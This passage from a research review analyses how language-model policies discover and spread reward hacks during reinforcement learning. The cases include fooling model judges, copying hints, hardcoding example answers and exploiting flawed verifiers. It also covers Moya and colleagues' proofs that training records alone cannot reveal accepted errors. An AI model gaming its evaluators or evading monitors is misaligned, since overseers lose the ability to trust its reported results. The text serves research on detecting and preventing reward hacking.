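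All of this evidence comes from one small policy, and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of it. The experiment shows that propensity matters when researchers artificially raise it for patterns they already know. Arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues offer some further support. Gupta and Joshi note that the damage in those experiments also followed the product of how often the policy initially produced the trigger and how much advantage the trigger gave. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

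### Why hard prompts make exploits pay

Lyu and colleagues ran each of the four main judges on two sets of problems. The policy solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. Exploitation occurred on the hard problems in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs and never on the easy ones. Some patterns on the easy problems were rewarded up to 9.4 times per step and still didn't grow.

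The advantage explains much of this. In a group where the evaluator accepts a share *q* of the attempts, the mean reward is *q* and the standard deviation is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), so an accepted attempt has the advantage

(1 − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)) = √((1 − *q*)/*q*)

An accepted exploit in a group of eight attempts gets an advantage of about +2.65 if no other attempt passes, but only +0.38 if six others do. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems.

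Rejected exploits count too, with a negative advantage of −√(*q*/(1 − *q*)). Averaging over accepted and rejected instances gives a pattern's mean advantage, (*f* − *q*)/√(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is the gradient of the simplified policy again, without the factor *p* and rescaled. For the two patterns of the worked example, this gives:

| | Produced 2%, accepted 61% | Produced 0.5%, accepted 90% |
|---|---|---|
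| Rewards per step | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Mean advantage on hard problems | +0.98 | +1.69 |
| Mean advantage on easy problems | −0.06 | +0.54 |
| Total advantage per step, hard | +5.0 | +2.2 |
| Total advantage per step, easy | −0.3 | +0.7 |

On easy problems, the first pattern still receives three rewards per step, but ordinary answers do slightly better, so training makes the pattern rarer. The score that combines propensity with mean advantage separated exploited from unexploited patterns in 99.3% of pairs, even better than exposure did, mainly because it ranks the patterns on easy problems lower.

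Prime Intellect found that easy tasks can also lead to hacking. It gave a small model writing tasks with up to nine checkable requirements and added a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When only the easiest requirement was active, the model met it from the start, and half of the outputs contained "silver" by step 47. With seven requirements, which the model could learn gradually, it took 77 steps for "silver" to appear in half of the outputs. When the model had to meet every requirement to score at all, it almost never did, and "silver" dominated its outputs by step 38.

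The difference probably comes from how the rewards combine. The hidden word adds a bonus to the reward for a good answer, so once every answer meets the requirement, only the word still makes rewards differ within a group. A worthless answer that fools Lyu's judges gets no more reward than a correct one, so it has little advantage when correct answers are common.

### Exploits that stay out of reach

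In the three control runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy didn't exploit any pattern within 300 steps. If their timing formula held at an exposure of 0.03, exploitation would begin after roughly ten thousand steps. This figure is only illustrative because it is far beyond the range of the data, but it shows that a short run without exploitation doesn't establish that an exploit is unreachable.

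In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking and mostly failed. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed verifier, and each problem description contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied the mix of exploits, the settings and the number of turns. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed verifiers' scores and a secure verifier's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap came from genuine but buggy attempts that passed weak tests.

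Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor", meaning that a learner still finds rare hacks but takes longer. It rewarded one word at a time in the forest stories and counted the steps until half of the stories contained it. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at the start and needed 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and needed 45, while "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% after 100 steps. The starting rates are all multiples of 1 in 640, so the one for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. These words are not extremely rare. The 14 patterns in Lyu's original policy were together about fifteen times rarer than "Tuesday", and a single pattern was rarer still. Prime Intellect also says that hacking requires a nonzero starting probability.

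Sometimes a policy finds an exploit that nobody planted or deliberately rewarded. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Li and colleagues that trained a policy on mathematics against a model judge, in ten runs that differed only in their random seeds. In five runs the policy collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. Whether a rare exploit appears early enough in training is partly luck, so several runs without one are weak evidence that the next run won't find it.

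### What moves the onset

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems, using 33 training recipes and models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most of the runs, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and the policy could earn the full reward by writing its own version. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

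A higher hacking rate before training didn't reliably lead to an earlier onset. One policy started with a higher rate than another but took substantially longer to reach the halfway point. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem also shifted the onset, even with the same starting policy. The onset also varied by chance. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five real runs to predict the median of five more runs with the same recipe, the error averaged 23.5%.

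Deng and colleagues' simulator did better than that. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other response, and updates them based on how training changed them in earlier runs. After fitting it to ten runs of the small model, they predicted the median onset of hacking in the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. They also used it to select four problem orders that should delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones.

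These results appear to contradict those of Lyu and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Deng's starting rate measures how often the model attempts a hack, including attempts that fail and so earn no extra reward. Deng's onset also includes the time an exploit takes to spread to half of all attempts, while Lyu's requires a rise of only five percentage points. Some of the findings agree. More attempts per problem led to earlier onset, as expected if each step then contains more rewarded exploits. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suspect that the hard problems at the end produced too few correct answers to compete with the hacks.

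In one variant, the policy could pass by satisfying only the examples shown in the prompt. At first, more of the passing programs had ordinary mistakes than had the example answers written into them. Programs with the answers written in eventually became dominant, probably because copying the answers works on almost any problem, whereas a faulty algorithm passes only when its fault doesn't affect the examples.

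Onsets also varied widely when Wang, Hao and colleagues (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) added a bonus for one superficial feature to an otherwise normal judge that scores writing against a list of criteria. They tested four features on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight settings the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting as early as step 68 for blessing phrases in medical answers and as late as step 478 for self-praise in an instruction-following task. In the other two it never did, which they attribute to the rarity of the feature in those tasks.

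They explain the timing by how often the feature accompanied good work early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful answers have the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. The ratio was 0.53 for the self-praise that took 478 steps and 1.02 for the blessing phrases. Within each set of tasks, a higher ratio always went with an earlier onset, although each set had only three cases. This is probably because ordinary training makes a feature more common if it tends to appear in good answers, even before the bonus has had much effect.

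| Experiment | What counts as the onset | Relation to the starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Accepted exploits of one pattern rise by five points | Falls as about one over exposure |
| Prime Intellect | Half of the outputs contain the rewarded word | Above about 1%, each doubling saves three to five steps |
| Deng and colleagues | Half of the attempts are hacks | No reliable relation across policies |
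| Wang and colleagues | The bonus and the feature both pass set thresholds | Timing follows the feature's link with success |

The experiments support the claim that a policy learns an exploit only if it already produces it at some rate and the evaluator rewards it more than the alternatives, and that a higher starting rate usually helps. They don't yield a single formula for the delay. In Prime Intellect's stories, "forgotten" was 25 times as common at the start as "copper" but reached the halfway mark only four times as fast. If the delay were inversely proportional to the starting rate, it would have been 25 times as fast. Later measurements also reflect more of the exploit's growth after discovery, which follows a different pattern from discovery itself.

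### Fuzzers get credit for partial progress

Security researchers also search for exploits automatically, with programs called fuzzers that run a target on millions of generated inputs. Like a policy, a fuzzer starts with some inputs and tries variations, but it usually gets much more feedback than a final result.

The widely used fuzzer AFL modifies the target program to record which branches of its code each input reaches. If an input reaches a new branch, AFL saves it and changes it further, even if it hasn't caused a crash. The search can therefore build up a complicated input in stages.

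*Angora* (Chen and Chen, 2018) went further and measured how close an input comes to the next branch. Suppose a program enters a branch only if a number in the input equals 5,000. A random 32-bit number has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching. Angora treats the condition as a distance, |number − 5,000|. When it changes the number from 100 to 101, the distance shrinks from 4,900 to 4,899, so it keeps increasing the number. If a branch has two conditions, Angora splits them and satisfies one at a time. It also traces which bytes of the input affect a condition, so it can change only those.

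In a program with more than 2,000 planted bugs, Angora triggered 1,541 in about 45 minutes, while AFL triggered one in five hours. The planted bugs suited Angora because each required the input to match a particular value. Its lead was smaller on ordinary software. In a tool that reads photo metadata, for example, Angora found 52 distinct crashes and AFL found 19.

A learner rewarded only for final acceptance has no such distance to follow. In the example above, inputs of 100 and 4,999 would both score 0. If every attempt in a group scores 0, the policy learns nothing about the task from that group.

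*NEUZZ* (2018) deals with the missing gradient differently. Gradients work poorly on ordinary programs because their behaviour can change abruptly at every branch, so this fuzzer trains a neural network to predict which branches an input will execute and differentiates the network instead. Its value is disputed. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, found that AFL covered more code than NEUZZ on 20 of 23 programs. In *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (2024), NEUZZ's developers, She, Pei and colleagues, attributed the result to errors in the new test setup and reported that a corrected version beat AFL on all four programs they tried. They did not compare it with AFL++, the newer fuzzer that performed best in the re-evaluation.

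One objection by Nicolae and colleagues still holds after the dispute. The network learns only about branches that earlier inputs have reached, so its gradient can't guide the fuzzer toward a new one. The fuzzer finds new branches only by accident. This limitation is more severe in reinforcement learning, where each update uses only the inputs in the current sample and their scores.

### Exploits that need several steps

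An exploit that requires three unusual actions in one attempt, each with an independent probability of 1%, would occur about once in a million attempts. With 256 attempts per training step, the policy would produce it about once in 3,900 steps. A fuzzer that could detect each action and save its progress would need about 100 attempts per action, or 300 in all.

In Dullien's attack on the linked list, only the last of nine inputs reveals the defender's secret. A learner rewarded only for the secret would get nothing if it arranged the memory correctly but chose the wrong final input. Exploits that corrupt a component in one step and use it in a later one are rare in training records partly for this reason, and partly because the policy has a limited view of the evaluator. The lack of intermediate reward makes the policy less likely to stumble on such an exploit, but once it produces a complete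 one, the update reinforces every action in that attempt, including useless ones.

The three probabilities are rarely independent, and honest work can raise some of them. An agent that fixes bugs has good reasons to list files, read test scripts and change configuration. Training reinforces these actions when they help with real solutions, but they may also be the first two steps of an exploit. The odds ratios that Wang and colleagues measured are consistent with this, although they were for properties of a text, not steps in a plan.

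Some evaluators also give partial credit. If the reward is the number of passed tests, an exploit that fakes one result raises the reward immediately, and the policy can later extend it to other tests. An agent can also get feedback during an attempt without any credit from the evaluator. For example, it may learn from an error message that a file exists or that a command lacks permission, and adjust its next action. This is closer to how Angora searches, except that the agent's progress stays within the attempt and affects the parameters only if the attempt scores well.

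### What the policy knows beforehand

A fuzzer depends heavily on its starting inputs, and a language model starts with far better ones. Random character changes would almost never produce the nine-line configuration file that defeats SWE-bench. But a language model has learned from public code and documentation what such files look like and what they can do, so the whole file may be only a few plausible choices away from an ordinary patch. Pretrained knowledge can thus replace partial credit, because the policy doesn't have to discover each part of the exploit through reward.

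A model can know an exploit without tending to use it. EleutherAI fine-tuned four models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When prompted to find exploits, two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's low propensity to exploit is why the smaller Qwen models learned to hack so slowly in reinforcement learning.

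Text alone can change this propensity. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss reward hacking by Anthropic's model Claude but don't demonstrate it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The models then hacked more or less often, depending on the documents. Two policies with the same skills and the same evaluator can therefore start reinforcement learning with different propensities to hack.

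A learner can produce its first exploits without planning them. In a follow-up study, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and examined its reasoning at several points in training. At an early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5% of 56 successful exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". In those cases the model had reasoned as if solving the problem and had written code that happened to fool the verifier. At a later checkpoint, only 16.7% of 192 exploits lacked such words, so a larger share involved reasoning about the grader. Four exploit types were absent from the first measurements, and the types that appeared late were generally more complicated. The study used supervised training on examples, so it doesn't show how long reinforcement learning would take to find the same exploits.

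## How training spreads an exploit

Once an evaluator has rewarded an exploit, the exploit competes with correct answers. Both earn a reward of 1, so the average reward depends on how many answers the evaluator accepts, not on how many of those are right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this competition in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic checker supplies the reward. The paper uses the acceptance probability *p*, which is the share of the policy's answers that the evaluator accepts, and the hacked share *q*, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

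### When reward rises and correctness falls

If the evaluator accepts every correct answer, the policy answers correctly with probability *p*(1 − *q*). By the product rule,

growth of correctness = (1 − *q*) × growth of *p* − *p* × growth of *q*

The policy gains correctness as the evaluator accepts more of its answers and loses it as errors displace correct answers among the accepted ones. Correctness therefore falls whenever

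*p* × growth of *q* > (1 − *q*) × growth of *p*

Suppose the evaluator accepts half of all answers and 40% of those are errors, so *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.4 and the policy is right 30% of the time. The condition for correctness to fall becomes 0.5 × growth of *q* > 0.6 × growth of *p*, so *q* must grow more than 1.2 times as fast as *p*. If both rise by one percentage point, correctness improves slightly, to 0.51 × 0.59 ≈ 0.301. If *p* rises by one point and *q* by two, correctness falls to about 0.296, although the reward rises by the same amount in both cases.

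The threshold is lower when *p* and *q* are higher. At *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, correctness falls if *q* grows more than 0.44 times as fast as *p*. When *p* is close to 1, it can hardly grow, so almost any increase in *q* lowers correctness.

Moya and colleagues prove that training produces a pair of policies that are hackable, as Skalse and colleagues define the term, if and only if this inequality holds at some point during training. The proof assumes that the evaluator stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps. Real training estimates the gradient from samples and takes larger steps.

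### Hack bias and leakage

Whether *q* grows depends on how the policy's parameters connect the different kinds of answer. Let *h* be the gradient of the log-probability of accepted errors, which is the direction of parameter change that makes them more likely fastest. Let *g* and *n* be the same for correct and for rejected answers. The gradient of the average reward is then

*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *q*)*g* + *qh* − *n*]

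Training moves the policy towards both kinds of accepted answer, in proportion to their shares, and away from rejected ones. The bracket can also be written as (*g* − *n*) + *q*(*h* − *g*). To get the effect on the hacked share, Moya and colleagues take the component of this movement along *h* − *g*, the direction that favours errors over correct answers:

growth of log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *p*(1 − *p*) × [(*h* − *g*)·(*g* − *n*) + *q*‖*h* − *g*‖²]

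They call the second term in the bracket *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it increases with *q* because errors contribute more to the gradient when they make up more of the accepted answers. The first term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors over correct answers, and negative if those changes favour correct answers over errors.

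At least while the three gradients stay roughly the same, a larger hacked share strengthens hack bias, which in turn makes the share grow faster. The same negative leakage that can hold back a small hacked share may be too weak to hold back a larger one.

The simplest case is a policy with three possible answers (one correct, one accepted error and one rejected) and a separate adjustable weight for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2*q*, so the error gains on the correct answer only if it makes up more than half of the accepted answers. Each accepted answer gets the same push whenever it appears, so the more common one gets pushed more often.

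Moya and colleagues also calculated both terms exactly for a small artificial policy that chooses among 48 fixed answers to each of eight prompts. All runs started with *p* = 2/3. The researchers varied the initial hacked share and changed the leakage by altering the features of the rejected answers.

| Initial hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
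| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 0.3 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rises |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.3 | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Rises briefly, then falls |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Falls |

Three of these runs had the same evaluator and started with the same shares of correct answers, errors and rejections, but they ended differently because their rejected answers looked different. Leakage was positive when the rejected answers resembled the accepted errors even less than the correct answers did, because pushing the policy away from the rejected answers then moved it towards the errors. Something similar might happen on hard tasks if most rejected attempts are elaborate honest work and the exploit is a shortcut, but the calculation used an artificial policy and doesn't establish this for language models.

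The formula also suggests why the hacked share stayed flat in Zhang's coding models, even when training ran for twice the original 400 steps. Both terms contain *h* − *g*, so both are zero if the same parameter changes favour errors and correct answers equally. In the largest category of wrong programs that Zhang examined, all 55 programs were different and none showed signs of a deliberate hack. Honest attempts with ordinary mistakes probably have much the same gradient as correct programs, whereas programs that use a distinctive trick have a different one.

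### A language model that learned to copy

To test the analysis outside its assumptions, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a digit puzzle. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule table. The evaluator checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and an error somewhere before it, so the model could earn the full reward by copying the hint instead of solving the puzzle.

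The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 320 answers in total. On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% and the hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions with this mixture showed the same pattern. With a second mixture, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

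This training used sampled gradients and an ordinary optimizer, so the effect doesn't require exact gradient flow. But the researchers had taught the model the exploit beforehand, and in both mixtures errors already made up more than half of the accepted answers. The experiment shows how quickly training can spread a common exploit, but not whether a rare one would have spread in the same task.

### What the training record can't reveal

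A developer watching the first run would have seen the reward climb to nearly 100%, as it would have if the model had learned the puzzle. Moya and colleagues prove that more detailed logging would not have helped the developer tell the two cases apart. The training record they consider includes every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but no information about correctness beyond the evaluator's verdicts.

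The proofs compare two standards of correctness that fit the same verdicts. Suppose two developers use the earlier median task with the same prompt and the same ten odd-length lists. For even-length lists, one wants the average of the two middle entries, and the other wants the upper one. A program that always returns the upper middle entry is an accepted error for the first developer and correct for the second. Both training runs produce the same record because the training calculation doesn't use either developer's intention.

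Moya and colleagues derive three limits from this kind of comparison:

- *Detection.* No monitor that uses only the record can tell a run with accepted errors from a run in which every accepted answer is correct. Its rate of true alarms in one case equals its rate of false alarms in the other.
- *Identification.* Even if a monitor knows that errors exist, it can't guarantee the right label for any accepted answer. Swapping the labels "correct" and "error" on all accepted answers leaves the record unchanged, so the monitor is wrong at least half the time under one of the two labellings.
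- *Selective control.* No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. After the swap, an update that was supposed to remove errors removes correct answers instead.

The third limit also applies to a common safeguard, a penalty on the policy's distance from its starting point. If that distance (measured as KL divergence) is at most 0.02, the probability of accepted errors can change by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. This bounds the damage, but the penalty doesn't distinguish errors from correct answers and can even undo an improvement.

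These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every standard of correctness compatible with the verdicts. A monitor with knowledge of the task can rule out many of those standards. For example, the renaming check that Helff and colleagues used on the train puzzles relied on knowing that a general rule should still work after the names change. A person or model reading the answers also has knowledge that isn't in the record, so the proofs don't imply that such monitoring must fail.

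### Audits with true labels

An audit provides the missing information by checking an accepted answer against the real standard. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training update:

1. Audit each accepted answer with a fixed probability, such as one in four.
2. Use the errors found to estimate which parameter change would make accepted errors more likely. With one audit in four, count each error four times to make up for the answers that nobody checked.
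3. Remove the part of this change that would also affect the overall acceptance probability.
4. Subtract what remains from the ordinary update.

Because of the third step, the correction doesn't slow the growth of acceptance. Accepted answers are either correct or errors, so any probability that the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers. The probability of errors falls if the correction is stronger than the reward's push towards errors.

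In the digit puzzle, the corrected runs reached 97.2% correctness when the researchers audited every accepted answer, which required an average of 293 labels per run. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2% with an average of 72 labels. Full auditing without the third step gave 98.4%, so the true labels account for most of the benefit. The third step mainly made training faster. By round 5, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with it and 65.6% without it.

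The labels in this experiment were always right, and every accepted answer had some chance of being audited. In the artificial policies, auditing only a small fixed subset of answers left the probability of errors high. An audit that shares the evaluator's blind spot would have the same weakness, because it would never mark the errors in that blind spot as wrong.

### Random errors mostly slow training down

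Experiments on noisy rewards can make evaluator errors look fairly harmless. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why in a model where the evaluator makes mistakes at random. It accepts each correct answer with one fixed probability (the true-positive rate) and each wrong answer with another (the false-positive rate). The average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is then

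(true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / standard deviation of the rewards

If an evaluator accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the difference between the two rates is 0.3, and training still favours correct answers. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as this difference is positive, such noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. If the difference is negative, training makes the policy worse. In their experiments on Python tasks with artificial noise, training also switched between improving and worsening the policy at a difference of zero.

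Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how noise affects training on short programming tasks. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a group of attempts. This reverses the group's advantages, so with a 20% chance of reversal the expected advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its normal size and keeps the correct sign. The model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free 89.0% at every tested rate up to 20%, and was two points lower at 30%. It fell substantially at rates of 40% and above. The confidence intervals are wide, and the interval at 20% noise includes a loss of 2.9 points.

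Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time the model saw a task, so no particular wrong answer could earn the reward reliably. They say these experiments don't model persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a small language model that guessed whether each program would pass, the best score was 70.4%, against 90.0% with real tests. With a larger judge, it was 87.1%. They did only one training run with each judge, and the judges differed in how often they erred as well as in the kinds of mistake they made, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of systematic errors.

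### Errors that the policy can trigger

The arithmetic checker that accepted any answer containing "python" shows that average error rates can mislead when errors are systematic. It accepted every correct answer, so its true-positive rate was always 1 and the numerator in Rad and colleagues' formula was never negative. The formula therefore predicts improvement or, at worst, no change, but accuracy collapsed. Rad and colleagues assume all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but this checker always accepted one kind, which the policy could learn to produce.

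Other errors of the same form did less damage. When Egashira and colleagues made "Certainly" the trigger word, the model put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse. With "python", the model wrote code-like text followed by an invented output. In each case the policy learned a style of answer along with the trigger word, and only the "Certainly" style was compatible with correct arithmetic.

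To predict whether a trigger leads to collapse or a plateau, Egashira and colleagues define its *conditional advantage* as the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated with an error-free checker. In experiments with many three-token phrases, common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rarer phrases with a negative value mostly disappeared during training. Even the rarer phrases appeared in at least 5% of the original answers, so these experiments provide little evidence about exploits that a policy almost never produces at first.

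A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers can also make training worse. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the true result, and training plateaued. When Egashira and colleagues removed half of this range, so that the checker accepted errors in only one direction, training did worse, probably because the reward pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

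Systematically rejecting correct answers was much less harmful. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, learned to insert repeated words that fooled the language detector. A policy gains reward by avoiding this kind of error, and can do so while still solving the task.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with an error-free one at regular intervals. One error-free step in ten repaired most of the damage in the plateau cases. For "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and every second step had to be error-free to prevent it. The policy usually kept the trigger even when its accuracy recovered. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty checker accepted them all and no longer affected learning, so the policy learned only from the error-free steps.

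### Measuring an evaluator's mistakes in ranking

Arunkumar and colleagues compare more realistic evaluators in their access-control experiments, again with a true score for every answer. Each request to the access-control system has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program can therefore check every combination and find the smallest sets of features that settle a decision regardless of the other features. The true score measures how well the reasons in the policy's explanation match these sets, and it penalizes both missing and irrelevant reasons.

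The researchers measured each evaluator's *selection error*, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations with different true scores, counting a tie as half a mistake. They also recorded whether it scored explanations too high on average (an optimistic evaluator) or too low (a pessimistic one). A developer can measure these errors before training because measuring them doesn't require a policy, although the researchers measured the ones in the table after their original training runs. In those runs, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each evaluator. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

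| Evaluator | Selection error | Average error in score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the cited reasons are sufficient | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only for missing reasons | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
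| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Can't tell some features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model that identifies the cited reasons | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency check, the policy included irrelevant reasons in its explanations, and the reported score was 0.940 when the true score was 0.667. The check for missing reasons had the same effect. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring only their length would have missed the change.

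The evaluator that checked only the decision had a different effect, which Arunkumar and colleagues call starvation. Almost every explanation stated the right decision and scored 1, so the attempts in a group usually had identical scores, which left the policy nothing to learn from. The policy received no update in 137 of the 150 steps. The high selection error did little direct harm because the evaluator rarely scored one explanation above another.

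Random misreading weakened the signal. With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one affects about 80% of explanations. A 5% chance did little harm, and the final true score was 0.821.

The last three evaluators in the table ranked explanations nearly correctly and did little or no damage. Late in training, the one with a missing rule gave scores more than 0.3 below the true ones, yet the policy did about as well as with the exact evaluator. The advantage measures each attempt relative to the rest of its group, so lowering every score in the group by the same amount doesn't change it.

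Arunkumar and colleagues argue that optimistic evaluators do more harm than pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking. Their original runs support this only after an adjustment for steps without a learning signal. The optimistic evaluator, a check for missing reasons, had almost the same selection error as the 15% noise. Final scores were 0.179 below the exact evaluator's average with the check, and slightly worse with the noise, at 0.193 and 0.223 below. The check looks more harmful after the adjustment because training with it had half as many steps with a learning signal.

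A second implementation gives clearer evidence. In it, the check for missing reasons caused a loss of 0.122, while the same noise caused losses of 0.018 in one run and 0.012 in another. The sufficiency check also caused some loss in all ten repetitions, which included two models, and the loss exceeded two standard errors in seven of them.

The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency check lowered performance by an average of 0.218 in the original runs but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the repetitions. Changing the number of trainable parameters or the numerical precision did not explain the difference. The policy's initial ability mattered in one comparison, where longer fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the performance loss from 0.017 to 0.087. Selection error and the direction of the scoring error can therefore help identify a risky evaluator, but they don't predict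 how much performance a policy will lose.

The model also padded its explanations of real access-control policies it had not seen in training. It had the highest overall score of all the models tested, 0.779, although its precision was among the lowest, at 0.702. The padded explanations included almost every relevant reason, and this near-perfect recall masked the low precision in the overall score.

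## Whether the optimizer is an adversary

An exploit can spread through training even though nobody wants it to. Security engineering developed in response to people who break into systems on purpose, and AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how much of it applies to a training run. Some of the disagreement arises because "the optimizer" can mean either the algorithm that updates a policy or the policy that the algorithm produces. That policy may have no representation of its evaluator, or it may reason about how the evaluator works. The table compares both cases with a human attacker.

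| | Human exploit writer | Learner with no picture of its evaluator | Trained model that reasons about its grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Violate a chosen security property | None; updates make rewarded outputs more likely | Possibly the score, the task, or some of each |
| Knowledge of the target | Documentation, source code, often a private copy | Scores only | Whatever pretraining, the task and its own exploration reveal |
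| Number of tries | Many on a private copy, few on the real target | Every attempt in the run, often more than 100,000 | The same, plus smaller tests within each attempt |
| Combining steps without intermediate reward | Can plan them | Has to produce the whole sequence by chance | Can plan them |
| Response to a patch | Studies it and reuses old workarounds | The old exploit stops earning reward, and another may take its place | Can look for a way around it within the same attempt |

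The middle column fits the small policies that Lyu and colleagues trained. When they blocked one worthless answer, training usually shifted the policies to the remaining one with the highest exposure. A human attacker would have started by examining the new rule, but no part of the training process did that.

A single run can move from the middle column to the last one. The algorithm stays the same, but the policy may begin to consider what the evaluator checks. Two searches then run at once. The updates search across attempts using only the scores, while the policy searches within an attempt and can use error messages, documentation and its own reasoning.

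### Optimization without an opponent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) that security thinking applies even when nobody is attacking. The piece is a fictional conversation between a security professional and a philanthropist. Its example is a program that takes one kilobyte of input and so has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program misbehave. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, the program won't receive a bad one before the end of the universe. But somebody who understands the program may be able to construct one directly.

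Any process that selects strongly for certain outcomes can push a program into states its designer never imagined. The philanthropist concludes that security is hard because the attacker may be cleverer than the programmer, but the professional responds, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." If the program has no bad inputs, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference.

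The conversation also distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from "security mindset", which means looking for assumptions the design could do without. Hiding a file of passwords in a protected part of the disk is an example of ordinary paranoia. With a security mindset, a designer might store only a one-way hash of each password (a scrambled form that nobody can feasibly reverse), so that the system no longer depends on the file staying secret. The repairs in the BenchJack audit differ in the same way. SWE-bench's filter blocked one route of attack, while AgentBench's new grader no longer relied on answers being harmless to run.

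A learner with no representation of its evaluator falls between the random inputs and the expert in Yudkowsky's example. Its outputs are far from random, since they come from a model trained on human text and code, but it can't derive a bad input from the evaluator's design. If the policy's chance of producing any bad input were close to 10⁻²³⁰⁰, training would never reward one, however strongly the updates favoured high scores. EleutherAI's models were slow to discover even flaws that their prompts hinted at. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies to such a learner only where the policy already sometimes produces the exploit, or where other training makes the exploit more common.

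Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) illustrates the same idea with random numbers. A single draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. The largest of 128,000 draws, the number of attempts in a run by Egashira and colleagues, exceeds 4 about 98% of the time. The example has no adversary, and Garrabrant stresses that any optimization, adversarial or not, can turn a very small probability into a large one.

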